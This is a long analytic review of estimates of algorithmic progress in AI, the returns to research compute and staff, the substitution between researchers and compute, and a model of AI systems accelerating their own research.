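Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates. If algorithmic progress is speeding up, the ratio understates the return, because A is still growing more slowly than its balanced rate. For example, with β equal to 1, the input growing 3.3-fold a year, and g_A rising 20% a year, the ratio is about 0.15 too low.

The choice of input matters more. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so g_A is 1.10. OpenAI's research compute grew about 3.3-fold a year, which gives a return of 0.92. Its staff grew 1.6-fold a year, which gives 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues combine several inputs by weighting each one's growth rate by its share of research spending, which is correct if the company buys its inputs in the most cost-effective proportions. If compute and staff each received half the spending, the return would be 1.3. The return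 in the growth model is for experimental compute alone, and few published estimates use that input.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), though that estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The paper uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with test results on the same few collections of text. It modifies the Chinchilla formula so that the two inputs, model size and training text, count for more each year. The formula then treats a 2020 model as if it had more parameters and text than it really did, and the growth of this bonus measures algorithmic progress. On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold progress a year, usually rounded to three.

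The original 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With updated data it runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to a February 2026 review by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a lead author of the 2024 paper. The estimate also covers only pretraining.

The table compares it with newer ones, most of them from Ho's review. The last column applies the ratio rule, assuming research input grows 3.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's research compute did.

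| Estimate | Method | Yearly growth of A | Interval | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of loss in pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 0.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Remainder from time horizon growth | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | 1.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Capability scores, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.5 |
| The same paper | Capability scores, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | 1.9 |
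| The same paper | Capability scores, simple regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 | 2.5 |
| Scher, 2025 | Falling compute needed for a fixed capability | 16-fold | not given for the median | 2.3 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Personal judgment, all training stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1.9 |

Ho's interval is an 80% interval. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) weighed other evidence and judged the figure to be 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

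Taken literally, these figures imply a return from well below 1 to well above 3. On a logarithmic scale, the intervals matter more than the central estimates. Whitfill and colleagues' interval alone corresponds to a return between 0.6 and 3.0.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they count different gains as algorithmic. A statistical model of pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and other post-training. Benchmark scores and time horizons include some of the gains from these later stages, which can be large. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have with ten times the training compute. But the amount of compute used after pretraining is mostly secret, so nobody can yet fit a reliable trend to these gains.

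Scher's method measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute later models need to reach a fixed level of capability. Unlike the first developer to reach that level, later developers can train on the output of a model that already has the capability. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of a larger model called BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. Such savings do little to help the leading company go beyond its own best model. METR's trend follows the leading models, so catch-up figures probably overstate the A that belongs in the growth model.

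The method is also very sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute requirement falls by a factor of five every month, or about 240 million in a year, which is an implausible rate. Scher relies on the median across many such lines, but with so few models per line, even the median is uncertain.

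Selection bias also affects the more elaborate statistical models, which usually assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out in his *Note on selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* (2025) that developers differ, and that the quality of a developer's algorithms may be related to how much compute it uses. If so, the models attribute part of the effect of better algorithms to compute, or the reverse.

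An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the compute used in a typical training run quadruples every year, while true algorithmic efficiency doubles. Suppose also that, at any one date, a model with 1% more compute than average has algorithms that are 0.3% less efficient, perhaps because developers short of compute work harder to save it. A regression on compute and time will then underestimate how much larger runs help and attribute the difference to the passage of time, so estimated efficiency growth will be 4.9-fold a year. If the model with 1% more compute has algorithms that are 0.3% *more* efficient instead, the same regression gives an estimate of only 1.2-fold.

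The bias can therefore go in either direction. Ho calls the criticism potentially "devastating" for his own paper and says the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of its estimate. At that rate, the ratio rule would give a return of about 0.1.

Two comparisons help narrow down the rate of progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are not all that different. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the training needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This figure concerns one fixed target, so it doesn't depend on a regression across developers. It measures catch-up, and only in pretraining, but it still makes growth nine times slower than the 2024 estimate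 look unlikely.

Algorithmic progress of two- to fourfold a year seems reasonable for the period up to about 2024, though progress may have been faster since. If γ is still 0.454 and the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months while compute grows 4.1-fold a year, A must grow about 14-fold a year, with a return of 1.9. That is in line with Ho's newer guess, but any error in the recent horizons directly affects the result.

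### Estimates of the return

Erdil and colleagues tried to improve on dividing one growth rate by another. Where they had many observations, as for the chess program Stockfish, they fitted the law of motion with a noise term and estimated λ and β separately. For four other fields of software they knew little more than an average rate of progress, so they used Bayesian estimation, which starts with a deliberately broad distribution of possible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting distribution for the return had a median of 1, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5.

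| Field | Research input | Fitted return | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes per day | 0.82 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Authors publishing in the field | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors publishing in the field | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | Authors publishing in the field | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
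| Linear programming | Authors publishing in the field | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

For the four fields with author counts, the fitted return always falls between the simple ratio and 1, the median of the starting range. Each field has only one growth rate, so the estimate can move far from the ratio only towards that median. These rows are therefore better read as ratios with error bars than as independent tests of the law.

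These estimates also provide little evidence about compute, because they measure research input by the number of authors. Efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. The estimated return of 1.45 is the ratio of efficiency's growth rate to that of the number of authors, which implies that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year. If Erdil and colleagues had used an input that quadrupled every year, as training compute has, the same progress would have given a return of 0.67. They warn of a similar problem even when the input is only a headcount. In a young field, the number of people working on the leading projects can grow much faster than the number working on the subject as a whole, and it's often unclear which of the two drives progress.

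Stockfish is the only one of these fields with statistical evidence that the input affects progress, and its input is also the closest to experimental compute. Erdil and colleagues compared the fitted law with a version in which tests had no effect, and rejected the no-effect version (p = 0.004). But when they fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data, the law predicted the rest only slightly better.

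In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate a return of about 0.95 for OpenAI and give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If A tripled each year, a return of 0.95 implies that the input grew about 3.2-fold a year. OpenAI's research compute grew by close to that factor, and its staff by half of it. A return of 0.95 is therefore roughly what the growth model requires.

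Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1 in their 2026 calibration. For the numerator, they used threefold annual progress, from the 2024 paper. For the denominator, they assumed that researchers and experimental compute each grow threefold a year, based on annual growth in staff at leading companies (two- to threefold) and in the world's stock of AI chips (3.3-fold). They left out the compute that AI systems use to help with research because they had no figures for its share of spending.

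The agreement between 0.95 and 1 is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because both figures depend on efficiency having roughly tripled each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho now believes, the calibrated return would be 2.1.

Most of this evidence is consistent with a return to experimental compute between 0.5 and 2. This uncertainty matters mainly for forecasts in which training and experiments slow down at different rates.

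### Innovations that need large training runs

All of these estimates assume that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) disputes this and argues that much of the measured progress came from a few innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If so, A can rise because C rises, without further experiments.

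The researchers began by replacing components of a small modern transformer with older ones, one at a time. These included the method for tracking word order and the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed to reach a given loss. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as an older kind of network, but the measured figure was 7.9.

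The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design that reads text one piece at a time and was standard before the transformer appeared in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell as a power of compute in both cases:

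- transformer: excess loss ∝ C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: excess loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

The transformer's curve is steeper, so its advantage grows. To reach a fairly high loss it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times less. (The somewhat smaller figures in Epoch AI's account of these experiments differ from those in the revised paper.)

The exponents show how the advantage depends on scale. If the two networks reach the same excess loss with C_L and C_T operations, then C_L^(0.067) is proportional to C_T^(0.093), so C_L is proportional to C_T^(1.39). The transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM is the ratio of the two:

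A = C_L / C_T ∝ C_T^(0.39)

A tenfold increase in training compute therefore makes the transformer another 2.4 times as efficient by this measure, although nobody has changed the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues found one more gain of this type. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra compute mainly on larger models. The Chinchilla results of 2022 showed that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as model size. Following the older advice wastes more compute as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of 2023, the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. This is consistent with the twofold to fourfold saving that Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 for the largest models of the time.

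For a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the total gain since the LSTM is about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new balance of text and model size a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale a factor of 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a log scale.

### How strong is the evidence?

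Cunningham and colleagues overstate the case when they write that these results "show conclusively" that a single multiplier is the wrong model. Ho objects that the result relies on extrapolating small experiments across about five orders of magnitude, and that the dependence on scale might itself be different at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, their total gain of 3,360-fold changed to as little as 485-fold or as much as almost 36,000-fold.

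The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. They give the example of an older optimizer that people had long considered unsuitable for transformers, but that did nearly as well with the right settings.

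The historical data can't settle whether the multiplier is the same at every scale. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their 2024 model in which the exponents could change, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the version they chose (an R² of 0.88 to 0.91, compared with about 0.91).

Some dependence on scale is still very likely, though the size of the effect at the frontier is far less certain. Gundlach and colleagues measured different slopes for the two designs within the range they tested, and earlier work on speech models found the same difference.

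### What this does to the law of motion

Suppose that A consists of two parts, so that A = B · C^δ. B is what experiments have added, and δ is the rate at which existing algorithms become more valuable in larger runs. Then

g_A = g_B + δg_C

The law of motion applies only to B. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, dividing g_A by that rate gives the true return to experimental compute plus δ. With a measured return of 1 and a δ of 0.39, the true return is 0.61.

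Scale dependence changes nothing when both uses of compute slow down together, because it moves gains from one term of the formula to the other without changing the total. It matters when only one of them slows. For a horizon that doubles every seven months, with a measured return of 1 and no scale dependence, freezing either training compute or experimental compute would eventually lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. With a δ of 0.39, freezing training compute lengthens it to 23 months, while freezing experimental compute lengthens it to only 10.

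Cunningham and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which capability equals min(A, C) · C in the symbols used here. Better algorithms then help only while A is below C. If training compute stops growing, capability can never exceed C², however many experiments the company runs, whereas the growth model has no such ceiling.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the years since 2019, because the size of δ depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues examine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage relative to an ordinary transformer.

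The switch from LSTMs to transformers may have inflated the 2024 estimate of threefold progress, which goes back to 2012, and every return calculated from that estimate. It can't have contributed much to the growth of time horizons, because METR's trend starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also scaled up a transformer without several later improvements and got an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's 0.093. That difference implies a δ of only about 0.05.

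Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold annual progress is less exposed for another reason. They measured γ on models from 2024, so any steepness in modern algorithms already counts as an effect of training compute. Their estimate therefore covers only the advantage that modern algorithms would have had at GPT-2's scale. But this advantage is suspiciously large. Over six years, 3.5-fold annual progress compounds to roughly 2,000-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold at small scales since 2012, even after including other people's estimates of the gains from better data.

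Data may explain much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Ho thinks better data accounts for most software progress. He follows an argument by Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often synthetic text. Ho also notes that AI systems improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

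Progress through data doesn't have to wait for larger training runs, which would help with one of the growth model's problems. But companies buy much of their data, and Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, so only part of this progress comes from experimental compute. Another problem would therefore remain, because the ratio rule attributes all of the progress to whichever input is in the denominator.

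### Would the two growth rates match anyway?

Ege Erdil has argued that sensible allocation alone would make efficiency and resources grow at similar rates. If so, a ratio of these growth rates close to 1 would reflect how companies spend their money more than how much an experiment achieves.

This would happen, for example, in the extreme case above, where capability equals min(A, C) · C. Suppose the true return is 2 and training compute quadruples every year. The company gains nothing from improving its algorithms more than fourfold a year, so it only needs to double its experimental compute annually. Training soon makes up nearly all of its research compute, so the total grows almost fourfold a year. Someone who divides the growth of A by the growth of total research compute gets a return of about 1, half the true value. The rule would still work with experimental compute in the denominator,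 but outsiders rarely have that figure and use totals instead.

This version doesn't fit AI companies well, because it predicts that experiments' share of research compute will fall. The available evidence suggests that the share has risen, to somewhere around 80–90% at several developers. The general concern still applies, however, because companies decide how many experiments to run partly by how well research is going, and they have good reason to run more when algorithms are improving quickly. The growth rates of A and E can then move together even if additional experiments contribute little.

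Erdil and colleagues had this problem with Stockfish. To separate cause from effect, they needed something that had changed the number of tests without affecting the program's progress in any other way. They couldn't find a convincing example, even though the project publishes its daily test counts.

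## Could researchers make up for a shortage of experimental compute?

In the growth model, only experiments improve algorithms, so a company that runs short of compute can't compensate by hiring. Whitfill and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix. They replace experimental compute in the law of motion with a combination of compute and research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

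The exponent α is now labour's weight in research, between 0 and 1. If it is 0.33, 1% more researchers raise research input by half as much as 1% more compute. On the balanced path, the growth rate of research input is a weighted average of compute growth and labour growth. If training and experiments both grow as fast as total research compute, time horizon growth is

g_Y = γ[(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) · g_(E+C) + (λ/β)α · g_L]

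where g_L is the growth rate of labour. If compute growth and staff growth both halve, horizon growth still halves. Whitfill and colleagues find this plausible, because the same investment pays for chips and salaries. If only compute growth halves, they calculate that horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

They used a return to research of 0.95, staff growth of 1.6-fold a year and an exponent on labour (α) of 0.67, but they seem to have confused the exponents on labour and compute. They took the 0.67 from Ho and Whitfill, who use it as the exponent on compute. It comes from a guess that compute makes up between 59% and 75% of research spending, since an input's exponent equals its share of spending in a company that spends efficiently. Labour's exponent should then be 0.33.

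Later estimates of staff growth are also higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 2- to 3-fold a year at leading AI companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. The table shows how much horizon growth falls if compute growth halves while staff growth stays the same, assuming research compute had been growing 3.3-fold a year.

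| Yearly staff growth | Fall if labour's exponent is 0.33 | Fall if labour's exponent is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 46% | 42% |
| 2-fold | 45% | 39% |
| 3-fold | 43% | 35% |

A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would therefore double every 11 to 13 months after the slowdown, instead of every 14. The return of 0.95 is based on the assumption that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. If the return is recalculated for each row so that algorithmic efficiency triples annually, the entries change by at most three percentage points.

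The bottom row probably overstates the help from researchers, because these figures count all employees and research staff may be growing more slowly than the total. In Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings*, sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

Compensating fully for the slowdown would require much faster hiring. Suppose staff had been doubling every year when growth in experimental compute halved. With a labour exponent of 0.33, the company would have to increase its research staff 6.7-fold every year to keep algorithms improving at the old pace. With an exponent of 0.67, it would have to increase them 2.7-fold. Even then, the time horizon would grow more slowly than before, because researchers can't replace the compute in the final training run.

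### What the elasticity of substitution measures

Whitfill and colleagues' formula also assumes that labour always helps to the same degree, however scarce compute becomes. Each doubling of the research staff raises research input by the same percentage, even if the researchers are already queuing for machines. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function. It is a special case of a more general formula,

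R = [a · E^m + (1 − a) · L^m]^(1/m), with m = (σ − 1)/σ

where R is research input and a is the weight on compute. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The Cobb–Douglas function is the case where σ is 1.

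The table shows how research input changes as labour rises and compute stays fixed. All three start at 1, and labour and compute have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour rises tenfold | Labour rises thousandfold | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

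When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps research input however many researchers there are. When σ is zero, they are perfect complements, so extra researchers are useless without extra compute, just as extra taxi drivers are useless without extra taxis.

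The ceiling can be far away. If σ is 0.83, a company that increases its research staff tenfold gains almost as much as it would if σ were 1. Even with rapid hiring, that increase takes two to four years, so whether σ is slightly above or below 1 makes little difference for human researchers. It makes a large difference only if research labour grows by several orders of magnitude.

### Estimates from four AI companies

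*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Its data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

They inferred σ from the companies' purchases. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are close substitutes, a company should respond by buying far more compute per employee. If they are strong complements, it should keep roughly the same mix, so more and more of its budget will go to salaries. Minimizing the cost of research gives

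log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ · log(wage ÷ price of compute)

so σ is the slope of a regression line. Each company gets its own constant, which removes any lasting differences in productivity between them.

Much of the data required guesswork. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a market research firm, and didn't separate researchers from other employees. DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early accounts provided reliable wage figures, but Whitfill and Wu had to estimate the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. They priced compute at cloud rental rates for the chips each company had probably used.

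The data on research compute were the weakest. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, so their estimate of each company's research compute is a third of the training compute they found for its published models.

In this baseline regression, σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

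Their second version starts from the idea that useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. A test on a tiny model may reveal little about a training run a million times as large. What matters for research is then the number of experiments near the frontier scale, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. An experiment costs the price of compute multiplied by its size, so the regression gains a term:

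log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ · log(wage ÷ price of compute) + (1 − σ) · log(training compute)

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and frontier experiments, was now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is close to zero, researchers and frontier experiments are almost perfect complements.

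### Why one assumption reverses the result

The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level, wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a company uses 300 times as much compute for research. The ratio of compute to staff has risen 300-fold while relative prices have changed tenfold, which implies a σ of about 2.5.

Now suppose that the company's largest training run has also become 300 times as large, and that experiments have to grow in proportion. Each experiment needs 300 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 30 times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of experiments per researcher despite this price rise, so σ is zero.

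The assumption about experiment size therefore determines whether researchers' main complement became much cheaper or much more expensive. Prices and quantities of compute alone can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate of σ, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct. That counts against the baseline but doesn't establish the second version, since both could be wrong.

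The constant one-third ratio of research compute to training compute weakens the second version most, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because it means the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, which helps explain its apparently close fit (an R² of 0.98). The estimate of σ depends on how much staff numbers moved with relative prices, holding training compute fixed. They barely moved, but a company's headcount depends on many things besides the cost of experiments.

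The baseline estimate of σ, 2.58, is probably too high. Compute per employee and the relative price of labour both rose strongly over the decade, but AI companies bought more compute partly because they had discovered that larger models worked better. The regression attributes this increase to the falling price of compute relative to labour.

Whitfill and Wu also tried several other samples and methods.

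| Version | σ, baseline | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Some third factor, such as more productive researchers, could have raised both wages and compute per employee. To address this in the last row, Whitfill and Wu used general pay for skilled workers in each company's area to isolate wage changes unrelated to AI research.

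Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates how robust the baseline is. With different compute prices, the baseline estimate of σ falls just below 1, which makes researchers and compute complements. At a σ of 0.89 and with equal weights, research input could still grow more than 300-fold before reaching its ceiling. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is compatible with the two being either substitutes or complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

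### What each answer implies for a compute slowdown

The growth model should include researchers even if they and experimental compute are strong complements, because either input can be the bottleneck. When σ is below 1, research input grows in the long run only as fast as its slower-growing component, which since 2019 has usually been staff.

Suppose staff double every year and growth in experimental compute falls from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which is half the growth rate. If staff and compute are complements, staff limit research before the slowdown and compute limits it afterwards, so the long-run growth rate of research input falls by only 14%. If they are substitutes, the faster-growing input dominates in the long run. This is compute before the slowdown and staff afterwards, so the growth rate falls by 42%. Neither case gives the original model's 50% fall, which requires compute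 to be the binding constraint both before and after the slowdown.

The result could be closer to 50% if researchers' effective input has grown faster than their number, for example because better software tools have made each researcher more productive. These are also long-run rates, and a company might take years to approach them.

In the frontier-experiments version, if growth in training runs and experimental compute slows together, the number of experiments a company can run at a given fraction of frontier scale doesn't change, so algorithmic progress doesn't slow. Horizon growth falls by roughly a quarter instead of a half, because only the slower growth in training runs reduces it.

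But this version also fits past progress poorly. If experiments and final training had kept constant shares of compute, the number of frontier experiments would never have grown. Algorithmic progress should then have faded, provided that researchers can't substitute for experiments and β is positive. The version fits better if experiments' share of research compute rose, as the spending estimates suggest. A move from 55% experiments and 45% final training to 90% and 10% would let a company run about seven times as many experiments for each frontier training run.

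### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) gives the most detailed argument that researchers could get by without more compute. He mainly considers a future where AI systems do the research, but most of his points apply to human researchers too.

Davidson was replying to an Epoch AI article that used a σ of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. With equal weights, that value would limit research to about six times its present pace, even with unlimited researchers. Other estimates he had heard of, for the wider economy, imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

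Davidson doubts that such estimates carry over to AI. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so they are untested for changes of several orders of magnitude. Most of them also measure only the short-run response of output. A factory that doubles its workforce without adding machines will be crowded at first, but it can reorganize over the years. Davidson draws on a hypothesis by Charles Jones that firms eventually adopt production methods suited to whichever input is abundant, which would bring σ close to 1 in the long run.

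Manufacturing studies also count workers without measuring their ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could achieve more with the same compute than a larger number of average ones.

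His more direct argument is that researchers can get more out of their compute by testing ideas on smaller models, choosing experiments more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and writing more efficient code. A washing-machine factory has nothing equivalent to running a smaller experiment. Better algorithms also let a company do more with the compute it already has. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

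Researchers can also improve AI in several ways, including better training data and better software around a finished model, so if a lack of compute blocks one, they can try another. Davidson therefore finds it implausible that compute would limit progress to less than ten times today's pace, and he thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would become a serious constraint only after research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

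These limits are the weak point because he reaches them largely by intuition. He says he thought through what an abundance of researchers could do and talked to people in the field, but he has no measurements of how much compute the extra researchers could save.

### Do small experiments give the right answers?

One objection to relying on small experiments is that their results may be misleading. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research that found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

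Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the 0.39 power of training compute. If so, an experiment using a thousandth of frontier training compute would show an advantage about 15 times smaller than at the frontier, and a researcher comparing several ideas at that scale could easily discard the best one. But Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern with small models, so a careful series of small experiments can recover some of what a single one misses, which is the kind of substitution Davidson has in mind.

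He also argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute. The world can therefore run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. A commenter on his article replied that any one company needn't be running fewer experiments. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still devote half its training budget to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run.

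The commenter has the stronger argument. Davidson thought, though not confidently, that companies had scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute. The available spending data suggest the opposite for recent years, since final training runs seem to take a smaller share of research compute than they used to. Leading companies probably ran more frontier experiments as a result, so steady algorithmic progress doesn't show that these experiments are unnecessary.

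Another commenter objected to low values of σ in general. By that commenter's estimate, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become such a severe bottleneck that more compute was almost worthless, but AI companies clearly still value it. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against low values of σ when the input is raw compute. He found it less persuasive when the input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less.

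Experiments also take time, and researchers often need one result before they can plan the next test. Davidson grants that this limits the speed of research, whatever the values of σ and the compute budget. Hiring more researchers can't shorten a month-long training run, though researchers may find ways to learn the same thing from a shorter one.

### What experiments and surveys could show

Past purchases are a poor guide to σ because companies choose staff and compute together, for reasons outsiders can't see. To avoid this problem, Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment that gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measures how much each group improves its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomizing the number of researchers as well, but warn that this would be expensive. Using AI systems as the labour would be cheaper, though the results might not hold for people.

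The cheapest option is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. These three answers are enough to calculate λ, σ and the weights in the general formula. The third answer gives λ directly. If progress would be twice as fast, λ is 1, and if it would be 50% faster, λ is about 0.58. The survey would also help forecasters estimate how quickly algorithmic progress adjusts to a compute slowdown.

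Estimating σ would be much harder. With λ at 1 and equal weights, doubling the researchers alone speeds up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. No manager can predict progress that precisely. Questions about a tenfold increase would separate the cases better, since progress would be 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times as fast, but few managers have seen a team grow tenfold with the same compute.

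Randomized experiments face the same problem, so they would need large differences between groups. They would also have to last long enough for researchers to change how they work, or they would measure only the short-run σ that Davidson considers too low. Experimenters would also need to keep teams from borrowing each other's results, because a team with little compute could otherwise rely on experiments run by a team with more.

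This would test the assumption separating Whitfill and Wu's two versions only if the experiment also varied the size of the model that the research is meant to improve. Some teams would look for methods that work in small training runs, while others would look for methods that work in very large ones, with the same staff and compute. If the second group made much less progress, useful experiments would indeed have to grow with frontier models. Ho and Whitfill also suggest a direct test of whether improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones, but note that only a handful of companies could do this at the frontier, because it requires enough compute for a frontier training run.

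## What changes when AI systems do the research?

In the compute-only law, a better AI system can't speed up research, because the equation has no term for how good the AI is. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

x = k · E^λ / A^β

and time horizon Y doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Suppose a company builds a system that can do everything its researchers do, but runs the same number of experiments as before. E and k stay the same, so each 1% rise in A lowers x by β%. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore impossible in this law as long as β is positive, but that follows from leaving out research labour and isn't evidence about what AI can do.

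### Adding AI to the law of motion

Cunningham and colleagues replace experimental compute with a broader research effort, R, which combines human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute. Inference compute is the compute used to run finished AI models, in this case the ones that do research. A more capable model gets more research done with the same inference compute. This creates a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and greater research effort improves the algorithms further.

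To see when the loop sustains itself, keep staff and every use of compute fixed and let A rise by 1%. Capability then rises by q%. Research effort rises by p% for each 1% of capability, or pq% in total, so R^λ rises by λpq%. But further gains have also become harder, which lowers x by β%. On balance, the growth rate rises if λpq is greater than β, or

(λ/β) · p · q > 1

The first factor is the return to research, p is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and q is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. The product of all three, S, is the strength of the loop.

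If S is below 1, AI's help is too weak to offset the growing difficulty. Progress at fixed inputs still slows, but only as fast as it would without AI's help if β were reduced to β(1 − S). If S is exactly 1, A grows exponentially even if outside inputs don't grow. If S is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as S stays above 1.

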